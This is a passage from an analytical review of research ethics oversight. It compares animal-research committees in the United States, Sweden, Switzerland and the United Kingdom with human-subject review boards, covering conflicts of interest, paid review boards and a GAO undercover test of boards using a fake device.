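Application forms can add to the problem by leaving out questions about benefits. *Breaking Barriers to Ethical Research* (Vardigans and colleagues, 2019) examined application forms from leading Canadian research universities, and Milford and colleagues cite it among their evidence that forms rarely require applicants to describe the benefits. Better forms would not be enough, however. All four universities in Schuppli's study required applicants to describe the value of the research and to say whether they had considered replacing the animals,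 and committee members still concentrated on harm.

### Searching for alternatives to animals

Replacement comes closer to the question of purpose than the other two Rs, because a committee that takes it seriously has to ask whether the experiment needs animals at all. In *Institutional animal care and use committees*, Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on why American committees struggle to do this. No rule requires members to know the field under review or the methods that could replace animals, and Pippin and colleagues think no committee could be expert in so many areas. Researchers must consider alternatives to procedures that cause more than momentary or slight pain, but they need not use those alternatives. They must also assure the committee that the study does not duplicate earlier work, but the committee need not check.

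Pippin and colleagues add that nobody has to consider alternatives to painful procedures for species outside the Animal Welfare Act, which leaves out most laboratory mice and rats. This is true of the Act but too strong for institutions with NIH money, where OLAW's Policy covers all vertebrates and OLAW expects committees to consider the three Rs. Pippin and colleagues propose compulsory searches for non-animal methods for all species, reviewers with expertise in the subject, and fewer conflicts of interest. They also want funders and journals to stop treating committee approval as proof that a study meets ethical standards beyond those in the law.

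The article's authors have an interest in the outcome. Neal Barnard, one of the nine, founded the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal testing, and Pippin has worked for it. The article is a literature review with no new data, so its choice of sources matters. Readers can easily check its account of the legal duties against the regulations, and its central claim, that committees pay little attention to alternatives, matches what Silverman and colleagues recorded.

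Silverman and colleagues were more sympathetic to the committees. They pointed out that published alternatives are hard to find unless they are already in widespread use, and that researchers generally know the literature in their own field, so a committee might say little about replacement because nobody has anything to suggest. That explanation fits a field with no alternatives, but applicants' knowledge is no safeguard when a new method exists and they do not know about it or do not trust it. A committee without a specialist in non-animal methods could not tell the two situations apart.

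### The case for a division of labour

Defenders of the American system argue that committees are right to leave judgements about a study's purpose mostly to others. The Animal Welfare Act regulations give committees no power to prescribe methods or set standards for the design or conduct of research, and no American law or regulation requires a harm-benefit analysis. Members of grant panels know the field, while an IACUC may review cancer biology, surgery and animal behaviour in the same afternoon. Its members could easily block a valuable project because they did not understand it. They are good at reducing suffering, a goal that a veterinarian, a scientist and a member of the clergy can all agree on, and time spent second-guessing the grant panel would leave less time for the animals.

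On this view, society has already weighed benefit against harm through its laws, funding agencies and peer reviewers, and the committee contributes one specialised part. A speaker in a webinar hosted by OLAW (2016) said this weighing is so much a part of scientific decisions that people may not describe it explicitly, and others may therefore not realise it happens.

The claim about method has the strongest support. Committees spend most of their time on pain, procedures and death, and many of the changes they ask researchers to make are refinements. Still, about a third of the proposals involving pain that Silverman reread got no focused discussion of pain.

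The legal argument is only partly right. Silverman and colleagues think none of their committees carried out a harm-benefit analysis most likely because the law does not require one. But researchers must explain to the committee why the study matters and what it is meant to find out. The *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the handbook that American committees follow, says that for some projects, such as those with unrelieved pain, the committee is "obliged to weigh" the study's objectives against animal welfare. All 87 proposals in the recordings involved more than slight pain, though it is not clear how many involved pain that the researchers could not relieve. Canadian policy includes a general requirement to weigh harms against benefits, and Schuppli found that committee members there neglected it too. A clearer American rule might help, but the Canadian evidence suggests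 that committees would keep concentrating on method unless something else changed.

Peer reviewers surely know the science better, but they may not have compared its value with the harm to the animals. None of the twelve studies in Milford and colleagues' review followed a project through both the grant panel and the committee to check whether either made that comparison. Schuppli also notes that peer review lacks the community input that the committee is supposed to provide. Many committees do not leave scientific merit entirely to peer reviewers. In a national survey, about 55% of IACUC chairs said that their members had to give a proposal's scientific merit at least a cursory review, even after outside experts had assessed it. This is also a self-report, and the recordings suggest that such reviews, if they happen, seldom lead to much discussion of whether the research is worth doing.

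American officials do not think that committees can leave the purpose of a study entirely to others. The 2017 letter describes a conference session at which OLAW and the Department of Agriculture responded to hypothetical cases. In one, a researcher wants to test in mice whether a drug that suppresses a gene slows a disease. A committee member has read that, as the disease progresses, the gene becomes less active in humans but more active in mice. Some audience members argued that one paper was not enough to dismiss the mouse model, and that a difference between the species might itself be informative. The officials said that the committee should ask the researcher to explain how the paper affected the reasons for the study. The case also shows that a committee member sometimes knows enough to question a study's purpose.

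In another case, a trainee surgeon wants to compare the cost-effectiveness of two kinds of stitches, both already proven in patients, using ten rats for each. The hospital's university is paying for the project, which would meet a degree requirement for research experience. No grant panel has seen it, so the committee has nobody else's judgement of its merit to rely on. The officials said the committee must understand the benefits before it approves the use of live animals, and suggested it could ask whether the trainee could join an existing project instead.

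## Animal licensing outside the institution: Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

American committees seldom discuss whether an experiment is worth doing. This may be because most members work for the institution that wants the experiment, or because most are animal researchers. If either explanation is right, reviewers should discuss the question more often when the decision is made outside the institution or when lay members hold more of the seats. Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have all moved the final decision outside the institution, and Sweden also gives lay members as many seats as scientists.

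### What European law requires

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) covers research that could cause an animal at least as much pain, suffering or distress as the prick of a needle. A competent authority, which the state designates, must evaluate and authorise each such project before it begins. Member states had until 2013 to put these rules into national law and could choose what kind of authority to set up.

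The directive requires the authority to check that a project has a scientific or educational justification, or that some other law requires it, and that its purposes justify using animals. The authority must also evaluate the predicted benefits, check the project against the three Rs, classify how severe the procedures are, and carry out a harm-benefit analysis. It may not approve severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, unless the state has obtained an exemption.

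A European Commission expert group went further in its guidance, summarised in *Reviewing the Review* (Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues, 2021). The group advised reviewers to judge how likely a claimed benefit is, rather than automatically believe the applicant, and to be ready to reject badly designed projects.

After some projects end, the authority must also assess whether they achieved their objectives, how many animals the researchers used and how much the animals suffered. These assessments could show an authority how often projects produced the benefits it expected when it approved them.

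The directive requires evaluators to be independent of the people involved in the study. Its wording excludes the researchers themselves but not necessarily their employer. Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all went further and gave the decision to someone outside the institution. Switzerland is not in the EU and the UK has left it, but both also require a harm-benefit analysis.

| | Sweden | Switzerland | United Kingdom |
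|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One of six regional committees | The authority of the canton (one of the regions that make up Switzerland) | A regulator inside the Home Office |
| Who else reviews the project | A small group of committee members, which prepares a recommendation | An advisory committee | A review body inside the institution |
| What outsiders can read | Applications and decisions, on request | Applications are confidential | A plain-language summary; the licence is confidential |

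### Sweden: as many lay members as scientists

Swedish researchers set up the first animal ethics committees in 1979. Ten years later the committees' decisions became binding, and the state gave them equal numbers of lay and scientific members. Each committee now has 14 members: a chair and vice-chair who are lawyers, six researchers or technicians, and six lay people. Normally, four of the lay members come from political parties and two from animal welfare or animal rights organisations.

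The Swedish committees do not belong to any university and usually meet at a district court. They can refuse a project that a funder has already agreed to pay for. If members are unsure how an experiment will affect the animals, they can approve a smaller pilot study first, according to guidance for researchers in Akademiliv (2023). A central board hears appeals.

In the 2000s, when there were seven of these committees, the Swedish researcher Malin Ideland observed eight full meetings and four preparatory group meetings across six of them and interviewed 20 members for *Different views on ethics* (2009). She found that the committees talked almost entirely about refinement and experimental technique, and that members very seldom questioned the purpose of an experiment. In 2003 the committees approved 99% of the 1,733 applications they handled, some with changes, and rejected 22.

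Nearly all the interviewees told Ideland that their job was to weigh animal suffering against the purpose of the research, but most thought their committee discussed the wrong things. "We are only discussing questions about details," one animal rights representative complained, and a scientist who saw his role as helping research along agreed that little of the discussion was about ethics. Another scientist stressed the importance of scrutinising purposes but could not think of an example when Ideland asked for one. She explained that supervisors had usually stopped projects with strange purposes before they reached the committee. American interviewees similarly assumed that grant panels had already stopped such projects.

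Ideland gave several reasons why lay members did not change what the committees discussed. Scientists decided what counted as a relevant argument, even though they did not have a majority. Representatives of animal organisations learned to talk about pain relief and housing in scientific terms, because other members dismissed them as radicals if they talked about animal rights. Committees also wanted consensus, so they discussed how to reduce suffering, which everybody could agree on, rather than whether the research justified it, which would have divided them.

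Another reason is that lay members do not all want the same thing. One community member told Ideland, "I don't care about the animals at all, I just care for humans." Members like her may represent the public well, but they are unlikely to question a medical experiment. Animal organisations have only two of the 14 seats on today's committees, so Sweden is a much better test of adding lay people than of adding sceptics of animal research.

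Ideland's account depends on one observer's reading of twelve meetings, without the topic counts that Silverman and colleagues made from their American recordings. But complaints from committee members support it, and most of those who complained had no obvious reason to make their committees look bad.

A survey of Swedish committee members in 2013 found that the lay members from animal organisations were the unhappiest. Tjärnström, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Emotions and Ethical Decision-Making in Animal Ethics Committees*, analysed 74 responses, from about 46% of the people they believed they had reached. Members rated four statements from 1 to 5: that the climate for discussion was good, that others listened to them, that others took their contributions seriously, and that they could influence the outcome. The median total, out of 20, was 19 for researchers and 11 for members from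 animal organisations.

| | Researchers | Members from animal organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of meetings (median, 4 to 20) | 19 | 11 |
| Thought the committee considered all relevant aspects | 82% | 25% |
| Thought the committee considered the study's purpose sufficiently (median, 1 to 5) | 4 | 1 |
| Thought it considered the animals' suffering sufficiently (median, 1 to 5) | 5 | 3 |

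The two groups differed more over purpose than over suffering. This fits what Ideland saw, but someone who opposes most animal research would probably be dissatisfied with any committee that approves nearly everything, however carefully it weighed each case. The sample was small, with 29 researchers and 17 members from animal organisations, and unhappy members may have been more likely to reply.

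Tjärnström and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had not answered the survey. Several were afraid of seeming "too emotional" and thought that other members would take them seriously only if they used hard facts. Some said that lay people were at a disadvantage because members needed specialist knowledge or a higher education to be credible. Lay members had seats and votes but evidently did not have equal influence over the discussion.

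The committees' paperwork supports the same conclusion. Jörgensen and colleagues examined 18 sets of applications and decisions from 2017, four years after the directive took effect. None of the decisions described how the committee had assessed the three Rs, and most contained no harm-benefit analysis, although the law required both. A committee may have discussed harms and benefits without recording the discussion, but an applicant or member of the public who reads such a decision cannot tell why the committee thought the experiment worth doing.

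Part of the problem was the application form, which did not cover everything the law required. *Approved Ambiguities* (Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the gaps remained, using a random 10% of the eligible new applications that each committee decided in 2020, 44 in all. Two researchers separately scored each application against the legal requirements, then resolved their disagreements. Information about harm, benefit and the three Rs was often inadequate or absent.

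The Swedish Board of Agriculture, which is responsible for the committees, told Jörgensen and colleagues that applicants could leave out any of the 13 required points that were not relevant to their project. Each committee decides what information it needs. A committee can return an incomplete application and ask for more, so the form does not fully explain why members had so little information.

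### Switzerland: a harm-benefit analysis without evidence about the benefit

Swiss law forbids an experiment if the harm to animals would be disproportionate to the knowledge researchers expect to gain. As written, this is one of the clearest commitments anywhere to judging an experiment by its purpose. Researchers apply to their canton's authority and describe each planned study in detail.

Whether an experiment produces knowledge depends on how well researchers design it. Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016), in *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence of Scientific Rigor*, therefore looked for signs of good design in the applications. The Swiss federal veterinary office gave them access to its archive on condition of confidentiality. They examined 1,277 new applications from 2008, 2010 and 2012, all approved by the cantons, after excluding categories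 such as teaching and legally required safety tests.

They then checked each application for seven standard safeguards against bias.

| Safeguard | What the researcher does | Did the form ask for it? | Applications that described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Names in advance the main result that will answer the question | Yes | 18.5% |
| Allocation concealment | Hides from whoever assigns the animals which group comes next | No | 17.6% |
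| Randomisation | Assigns animals to groups by chance | No | 12.6% |
| Inclusion and exclusion criteria | Sets in advance which animals will count in the results | No | 11.4% |
| Sample size calculation | Works out how many animals a reliable answer needs | Yes | 7.9% |
| Blinded assessment | Hides from whoever measures the results which animals had the treatment | No | 3.2% |
| Statistical analysis plan | Sets out in advance how to analyse the results | Yes | 2.4% |

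The scoring was generous, because an application got credit if it described a safeguard for even one of its experiments. Still, 711 of the 1,277 applications (56%) described none of the seven safeguards, no application described all seven, and the average was less than one.

These omissions matter when assessing an experiment's benefit. Suppose a researcher tests a drug on sick mice and puts the first ten she catches into the untreated group. Weaker mice are easier to catch, so the treated group starts out healthier, and a useless drug appears to work. If she also knows which mice had the drug when she scores their recovery, she may see improvement because she hopes for it. With too few mice, she could miss a real effect. In each case the mice have suffered without anyone learning whether the drug works.

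An authority could estimate an experiment's expected benefit by multiplying the value of a reliable answer by the chance of getting one. If poor design cut that chance from 80% to 40%, the expected benefit would halve while the harm to the mice stayed the same, so an experiment that only just passed the harm-benefit test at 80% would clearly fail it at 40%. Swiss authorities do not calculate this way, and perhaps nobody could do so accurately, but they cannot make even a rough estimate without information about the design.

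Applicants did fill in other parts of the form carefully. Vogt and colleagues scored six other items, including the number of animals, the severity of the procedures, the use of a score sheet to monitor welfare, and what would happen to the animals at the end. The typical application supplied 80% of these. Most of the six concern the animals, so an official could learn much more about the harm than about the chance of a useful result.

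Authorities did not seem to demand more safeguards for experiments that would cause more suffering. Among applications in the most severe category, 10% described randomisation and 1.5% described a statistical analysis plan, compared with 19% and 3.4% in the mildest category. Applications for experiments on cats, dogs, rabbits and primates described somewhat more safeguards than those for rodents, but the difference could have been due to chance.

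The study could miss safeguards that researchers used without mentioning them, since someone who always randomises her animals may not think to write it on a licence form. Vogt and colleagues had also surveyed Swiss animal researchers, and the answers suggested that written reports understate how often researchers use these safeguards, though there was still much room for improvement. The 56% figure is therefore the share of approved experiments for which the authority had no written evidence on any of the seven points, not the share that were badly designed.

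The study also covers only approved applications, so it cannot show whether the cantons rejected others for poor design. It cannot show whether officials considered an application's purpose without recording this in the file. The applications all date from 2012 or earlier and describe Swiss practice at a time when researchers were only beginning to hear of the main reporting guidelines for animal studies.

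Vogt and colleagues rejected one possible defence of the authorities, that scientific quality is a matter for peer reviewers and officials need only check the three Rs and weigh the benefits applicants declare. They pointed out that some projects, including most from private companies, never go through peer review. They also found that peer review did not catch the same omissions later. Of 50 published articles that came from these applications, 23 described none of the safeguards. Applications that described more safeguards tended to lead to articles that did too, but the link was weak.

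Vogt and colleagues proposed turning the licence application into a preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypothesis, design and analysis before they start. Officials would then know what the experiment could show, and researchers could not change the question after seeing the results. Some researchers would worry that rivals might steal their ideas.

### The United Kingdom: a local review and then a government licence

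In the UK, a researcher needs a project licence from the Home Office under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. The application first goes to the institution's Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, where the veterinarian and the staff responsible for animal care, training and information advise on it. A Home Office unit then carries out the formal evaluation, including the harm-benefit analysis. As in the United States, colleagues see the project first, but in the UK they cannot give final approval.

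A second review may add little if the reviewers rely on each other or on somebody earlier in the process. The Rawle report, which the National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research (NC3Rs) commissioned and published in 2023, assessed how every stage of British review handles the three Rs. It found that local bodies may assume that the researcher and the funder have already considered alternatives to animals. Interviewees described the same gap in the United States, and in Britain the later government review did not prevent it. *Commission for advice*, a request for expert advice on how the local bodies should work, includes this concern.

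Penny Hawkins and Maggy Jennings of the animal welfare charity RSPCA described similar behaviour in *Ethics in AWERB*, a blog post for the UK Research Integrity Office. They wrote that many members of local bodies acknowledged that they did not really deal with ethical issues, and that the bodies could lack the expertise to question the value of a project's benefits or be reluctant to do so, especially once a funder had agreed to pay. Hawkins and Jennings gave no figures, and the RSPCA campaigns to reduce animal experiments, but the members' admissions match what American members told interviewers.

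Salter's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Towards a Socially Legitimate Ethical Review of Animal Research*, compared 15 policy and guidance documents for local review bodies with the views of 28 lay people in six online focus groups. She concluded that local review comes late in the design of research and concentrates on scientific and welfare risks. Her participants valued the idea of open discussion at an earlier stage, but they did not imagine themselves taking part in the local bodies' negotiations, so it may be hard to fill a vacant lay seat with someone who wants to question the research.

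Replacement has received more attention recently. In April 2025 the Animals in Science Committee's *AWERB Hub Workshop Report* (2025) recorded a session that gave local bodies practical advice on assessing it. The most substantial proposals came in September 2026, when the Home Office received a review of how licence applications work, which it had commissioned from the NC3Rs.

For *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), the NC3Rs analysed the application form and interviewed 25 people, including researchers, members of local bodies and staff of the regulator. It described a form so repetitive that some licences run to several hundred pages. Applicants often wrote at length about the general importance of their field without identifying the particular gap in knowledge they meant to fill. Some local bodies had written their own questions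 to check whether an applicant had looked properly for a way to avoid using animals.

The NC3Rs made 12 recommendations. The main one is a new section at the start of the application that sets out the gap in knowledge, the expected benefits, the reasons for using animals and the harm to them. Applicants would have to explain how they had looked for replacements and how they would keep up with new ones. New guidance would help reviewers judge how likely the benefits are. The Home Office would publish the whole section, so outsiders could read the justification the regulator relied on. The NC3Rs estimates that cutting repetition elsewhere would make a typical application about a quarter shorter.

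These changes would bring purpose to the front of the form, though six of the 12 recommendations concern harms and refinement and only three concern the scientific case for using animals. They are also only recommendations to the Home Office, and even if it adopts them, better questions may not produce better scrutiny. Swiss applicants had to supply a primary outcome, a sample size calculation and a statistical analysis plan, but most supplied none of these and still got their licences. Canadian forms that asked about the value of the research also did not shift committees' attention away from harm. For the new questions to improve scrutiny, reviewers would probably have to send back applications that did not answer them.

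Another difficulty is that a British licence covers a programme of work, which may contain many experiments. The NC3Rs found that applicants had to describe their plans either too generally to be meaningful or too specifically to stay accurate. Some institutions use a separate study plan for each experiment, and the NC3Rs wants all institutions to support this practice. Unless someone also uses these plans to examine the purpose of each experiment, the regulator may approve a worthwhile programme that contains experiments of little value.

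### What moving the decision changed

Under outside licensing, the organisation that receives the grant no longer makes the final decision. A Swedish university cannot approve its own project, and a Swedish committee does not have to accept a funder's judgement. European law also requires reviewers to weigh harm against benefit, whereas American committees can argue that no law requires them to. Because Sweden's files are open, Jörgensen and colleagues could pick applications at random. This is far harder in the United States, where researchers have mostly depended on institutions that agreed to take part.

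None of this evidence compares verdicts on the same proposals from inside and outside an institution, as Plous and Herzog's study of American committees did. Outside review may also deter researchers from submitting weak projects. Swedish applications fell from an average of 2,119 a year in 2008–2012 to 954 a year in 2013–2017, after the directive took effect. Tjärnström and colleagues think the more likely cause, rather than deterrence, was a new fee of 6,000 kronor per application, which led researchers to submit fewer but larger applications.

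The designs help to separate the possible reasons why reviewers do not discuss an experiment's purpose. Reluctance to offend a colleague cannot be the whole explanation, because Swedish committees include many people who do not work with the applicant, and they still discussed technique instead. The lack of a legal duty to weigh harm against benefit cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Swedish committees had that duty, and most of the decisions that Jörgensen and colleagues read contained no harm-benefit analysis. The number of scientists may still matter, but giving lay members half the ordinary seats did not shift the discussion to purpose.

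In all three countries, reviewers still learned about a project's benefits mainly from the applicant, who wants it to go ahead. Projects also still often reached reviewers after a funder had backed them and the researcher had settled the design. Hawkins and Jennings suggested that local bodies might do better to review plans before researchers apply for funding.

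## Review boards for research on people: conflict rules and paid review

Before approving a study, American boards that review research on people must by law judge whether the risks to participants are reasonable, given the expected benefits and the importance of what researchers will learn. American animal committees have no such legal duty. Congress made these institutional review boards (IRBs) a condition of federal health grants in 1974, after the press revealed that a government study in Tuskegee had left men with syphilis without penicillin for decades. If animal committees neglect a study's purpose mainly because no law makes them consider it, IRBs should do better at weighing it.

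### What boards must weigh

The duty comes from the Common Rule, a set of regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with 19 other federal departments and agencies. Under the wording reproduced in Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research*, researchers must minimise risks, partly by using procedures consistent with "sound research design". The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for studies of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever funds the research.

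According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, a majority of a board's members must consider any study with more than minimal risk, and at least one of them must be a nonscientist. Minimal risk means no more than the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. A single reviewer therefore cannot approve a riskier study on people, though one can approve a painful animal experiment.

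The duty covers only part of the question of purpose. Under the regulations quoted in *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among a study's risks. For example, if psychologists study which false messages best discourage people from voting, the volunteers who read the messages face little risk. The board can count the importance of the findings in the study's favour, but it should disregard the chance that somebody will later use the findings against voters.

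### How boards assess scientific value

Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024), in *Flying Blind*, reasoned that boards which take scientific merit seriously would have written guidance on how to judge it. They studied the 34 non-profit institutions with public materials that had the most submissions in an FDA database between 2018 and 2021, plus the University of California, Davis, where most of them worked. Together these accounted for about 40% of submissions from American institutions with boards. Two reviewers searched each board's manuals, checklists and templates for words related to 15 aspects of a sound clinical trial. A board got a full point for an aspect if its materials contained a single relevant word, and half a point if the reviewers disagreed.

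| Aspect of the trial | Examples of words searched | Boards with a match (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | design, procedure | 33.5 |
| Justification for the treatment | novel, benefit | 33 |
| Risks of the treatment | risk, adverse | 33 |
| Main and secondary outcomes | primary endpoint | 24 |
| Randomisation | randomize, ratio | 22 |
| How to measure outcomes | efficacy, measure | 19 |
| Reducing bias | blind, open-label | 18.5 |
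| Other differences between patients that could explain the result | confound, subgroup | 3.5 |

About half the boards (53%) mentioned reducing bias, and 10% mentioned confounders, the differences between patients in the last row. Some of the other published percentages are about three points higher than the counts imply, but this doesn't change the pattern.

Because the test was so easy to pass, the low scores are more informative than the high ones. Nearly every board's materials contain the words "risk" and "benefit", because the regulations use them. A document can also mention a placebo without explaining when one is acceptable, as Shum and colleagues acknowledge. But a board with no guidance on bias may work at a university where a separate scientific committee checks for it. The study did not examine what boards discuss or decide.

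Most of the 15 aspects concern design, and none directly covers how much the answer would matter, though design can affect this. Shum and colleagues cite a review which found that most psoriasis trials compared the new drug with a placebo even though effective treatments existed. Such a trial can be randomised, blinded and large enough, and so satisfy a board that checks only the statistics, without showing whether doctors should switch patients to the new drug.

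Interviews support the same conclusion as the documents. Shum and colleagues cite studies in which some IRB members admitted ignoring scientific merit and others felt unqualified to judge it. Waltz and colleagues heard much the same from members of both animal and human-subject committees. However, GAO found articles suggesting that university boards are slow partly because they try to improve a study's design instead of just asking whether it would harm participants. These boards evidently do look at the science, but improving a design is still a question of method.

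Boards seem to give much of their attention to consent forms. In 1996 GAO reported that some boards spent only a minute or two on each study, and often spent most of that time on the form. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (Eder 2023) describes a study of 28 nonscientists on the NIH's boards. They felt that other members listened to them, but a large majority saw the consent documents as their main responsibility. At academic medical centres, nonscientists and outside members reported feeling unprepared and not respected, like many of the lay members in Sweden.

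Consent may make boards less likely to question a study's purpose, since each volunteer can decide whether the study is worth the risk. But volunteers usually cannot tell whether a trial will answer its research question, and they may assume that the board has checked.

Eder also describes community groups that consider the purpose of research. A board of community members at Morehouse School of Medicine required researchers to show that their projects would help the community benefit from research. A group in the Bronx advised researchers on their proposals and told residents how the proposals responded to local needs, but it was explicitly not an IRB.

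### What a conflicted member may do

The conflict rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) is much like OLAW's for animal committees. A member with a "conflicting interest" may give the board information it asks for, but may take no other part in the first or any later review. For example, a cardiologist who consults for the maker of a heart drug may explain how the drug works if the board asks, but she may not argue for the trial or vote on it. The regulation does not expressly require her to leave the room, but some institutions' policies do, including one college's, CSS IRB's *SOP #36 Conflict of Interest and COI Disclosure for IRB Members* (2021).

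The HHS Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule, has explained that the conflict rule exists to keep review "objective, unbiased, and independent". The rule does not define a conflicting interest, and the FDA has recommended that institutions and boards decide what counts as one. GAO gives the examples of a member whom the sponsor employs or pays as a consultant and a member with a close relationship to the researcher.

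As with animal committees, the rule allows self-review, so a university may review a trial that will bring it millions of dollars. GAO found that neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations require boards to manage such organisational conflicts. At least one member must come from outside the institution, but the board can vote without that person present.

### How often members have industry ties

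*Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* cites a survey of 893 board members at 100 academic institutions. In the previous year, 36% had at least one relationship with industry, and members told their board about only two-thirds of these relationships. Nearly a third of those reporting conflicts took part in the reviews anyway.

Eric Campbell and colleagues compared surveys of academic board members from 2005 and 2014. According to GAO's summary, among members who said they had conflicts in 2014, 20% did not always disclose them, 32% did not always leave the room, and 25% voted on the study concerned. In 2005, 45% had not always disclosed their conflicts. The survey of 893 members is probably the 2005 one, and the disclosure figures may differ because one counts relationships and the other counts members who ever failed to report a relationship.

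The conflict rule was already in force in 2005, so the rule alone did not ensure disclosure. Practice had improved by 2014, although GAO's summary does not explain why. The 25% is a share of members with conflicts, a much smaller group than all members. It also depends on people admitting that they broke a rule, so the true share may be higher.

None of these figures shows that industry ties changed a decision. One conflicted vote rarely changes the outcome on a board that votes unanimously. A conflicted member may have more influence in the discussion, particularly if the board relies on that member's expertise. Eder cites a study of one board whose members deferred to the experts.

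Boards have ways to catch conflicts earlier. For its 2023 report, GAO selected 11 organisations that run boards. Nine required members to disclose conflicts on appointment, and ten reminded members at the start of meetings to recuse themselves if they had a conflict. Only one checked members' statements against Open Payments, the public register of payments from drug and device companies to doctors. That check takes little effort and, unlike the others, does not depend on members' honesty.

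### Boards that work for a fee

Some boards do not belong to a research institution. GAO calls them independent IRBs, but they are independent only in that they are separate from the organisations that conduct or sponsor the research. The companies that run them earn money by reviewing studies, and their clients include drug companies.

In April 2021, independent boards made up about 2% of the roughly 2,300 active boards in the United States, while university boards made up 56%. Yet independent boards reviewed 48% of the research on new drugs in the FDA's data that year, up from 25% in 2012. The FDA warned that the pandemic may have reduced the number of trials that universities and hospitals reviewed in 2020 and 2021. Two companies with private-equity owners, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the research that independent boards reviewed in 2021.

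Part of the growth came from government policy. In a large trial, every hospital's own board used to review the same study. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required a single board for most federally supported research involving several institutions, and independent boards have more experience in that role.

A university board's employer wants the grant, while an independent board's client wants approval and could take its business elsewhere. In a published debate, *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott argued that commercial boards have a fundamental conflict of interest. Three of the 11 experts GAO interviewed thought that for-profit boards in particular might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client.

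Refusals may also have little effect if sponsors can try another board. Suppose every board has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study. A sponsor that tries three boards in turn has about a 27% chance of getting at least one to approve it, provided the boards' mistakes are unrelated and an earlier refusal does not make later boards more cautious.

### The fake device

Congress wanted to know whether this kind of "IRB shopping" happened. According to Medical Device Daily, Representative Bart Stupak said his committee began investigating boards in 2007, after learning that Copernicus IRB had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. The committee asked GAO to test the system undercover. Copernicus merged with another board in 2012 to form WCG.

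Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. His investigators invented a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence, and a medical device company with only a mailbox for premises. They wrote a vague proposal to test a product meant to help women heal after surgery. The product matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* named it as Adhesiabloc and reported that the investigators had based it on a real product withdrawn from the market. The investigators sent the proposal to three independent boards, which they chose because those boards required less initial paperwork than others.

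| | First board | Second board | Third board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | A consent form that an eleven-year-old could read | Results of the animal tests that the proposal mentioned | A diagram of the planned incisions, and details of timing and location |
| How people there described the study or device | "Probably very safe" | "Awful" | The "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
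| Outcome | Approved, 7 votes to 0 | Not approved | Rejected unanimously, according to a member |

The first board accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance. It saw no evidence from animal tests and never spoke to the company by phone. None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. Kutz reported mostly safety objections from the other two boards, such as the manager's worry that the device could cause infection or sepsis.

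The investigators also set up their own board, which had no medical expertise, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS registered the fake board online, then accepted the fake company's assurance even though the application named that board as the reviewer. The assurance would have let the company apply for federal research money. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, and officials told Kutz that they did not check whether the information was true.

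Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identified the board that approved the fake study as Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new participants into existing ones. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies. OHRP added notices to its website explaining that registration does not mean anyone has judged a board competent.

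GAO's test showed that one paid board would approve a dangerous study from a company that did not exist. It did not show how common such boards were, because GAO tried only three and picked them for light paperwork. The other two were also paid, and both refused the study. The test also cannot show that paid review is worse than university review, because GAO sent nothing to a university board.

### The case for paid boards

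Defenders of paid boards point to speed, resources and consistency. The four independent boards that gave GAO figures took about a week from submission to first review, compared with three to eight weeks at three institutional boards. Two independent boards took about three weeks to reach final approval, compared with about 18 weeks at two institutional boards. These samples are too small to generalise from, but most of the experts GAO interviewed also described independent boards as efficient.

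Independent boards often meet at least weekly, and can pay their members and hire staff. University boards rely largely on unpaid academics who have other work. One expert told GAO that staff at boards with private-equity owners were well trained and well resourced, and that this made people trust their reviews.

A single board also makes the same decision for every hospital in a trial. This removes much duplication and inconsistency, but a mistake then affects every hospital. Under the older system, a strict board could keep a bad trial out of its own hospital.

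The defender in the published debate wrote that no data linked a board's profit status to the quality of its reviews, and that regulators' actions and accreditation suggested for-profit boards were as good as many academic ones or better. GAO's later figures do not support the second claim. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA found its most serious class of violation in 4% of all board inspections. The rate was 7% for independent boards and 10% for boards at private organisations such as businesses and research foundations, the two highest of any type. However, the most common failings in the FDA's letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and a board with poor records may still make good decisions.

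The independent boards in GAO's sample also took steps to protect reviewers from commercial pressure. Five of the six barred people involved in business operations from sitting on the board. Some stopped members from holding shares in the company or seeing its financial information, and kept reviewers apart from colleagues who sell advice on trial design. Institutional boards took similar steps, and four of the five barred people who raise research funding. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that the recommended practices, including these, led to more ethical decisions.

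GAO and Eder both found little evidence about how well any board protects participants, and Eder wrote that even less was known about private boards. Neither describes a study like Plous and Herzog's in which university and paid boards judged the same proposals. Such a study would be the natural way to find out whether being paid by clients makes boards more lenient. Researchers have tested that question by experiment among pollution auditors in India.

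### Oversight since 2023

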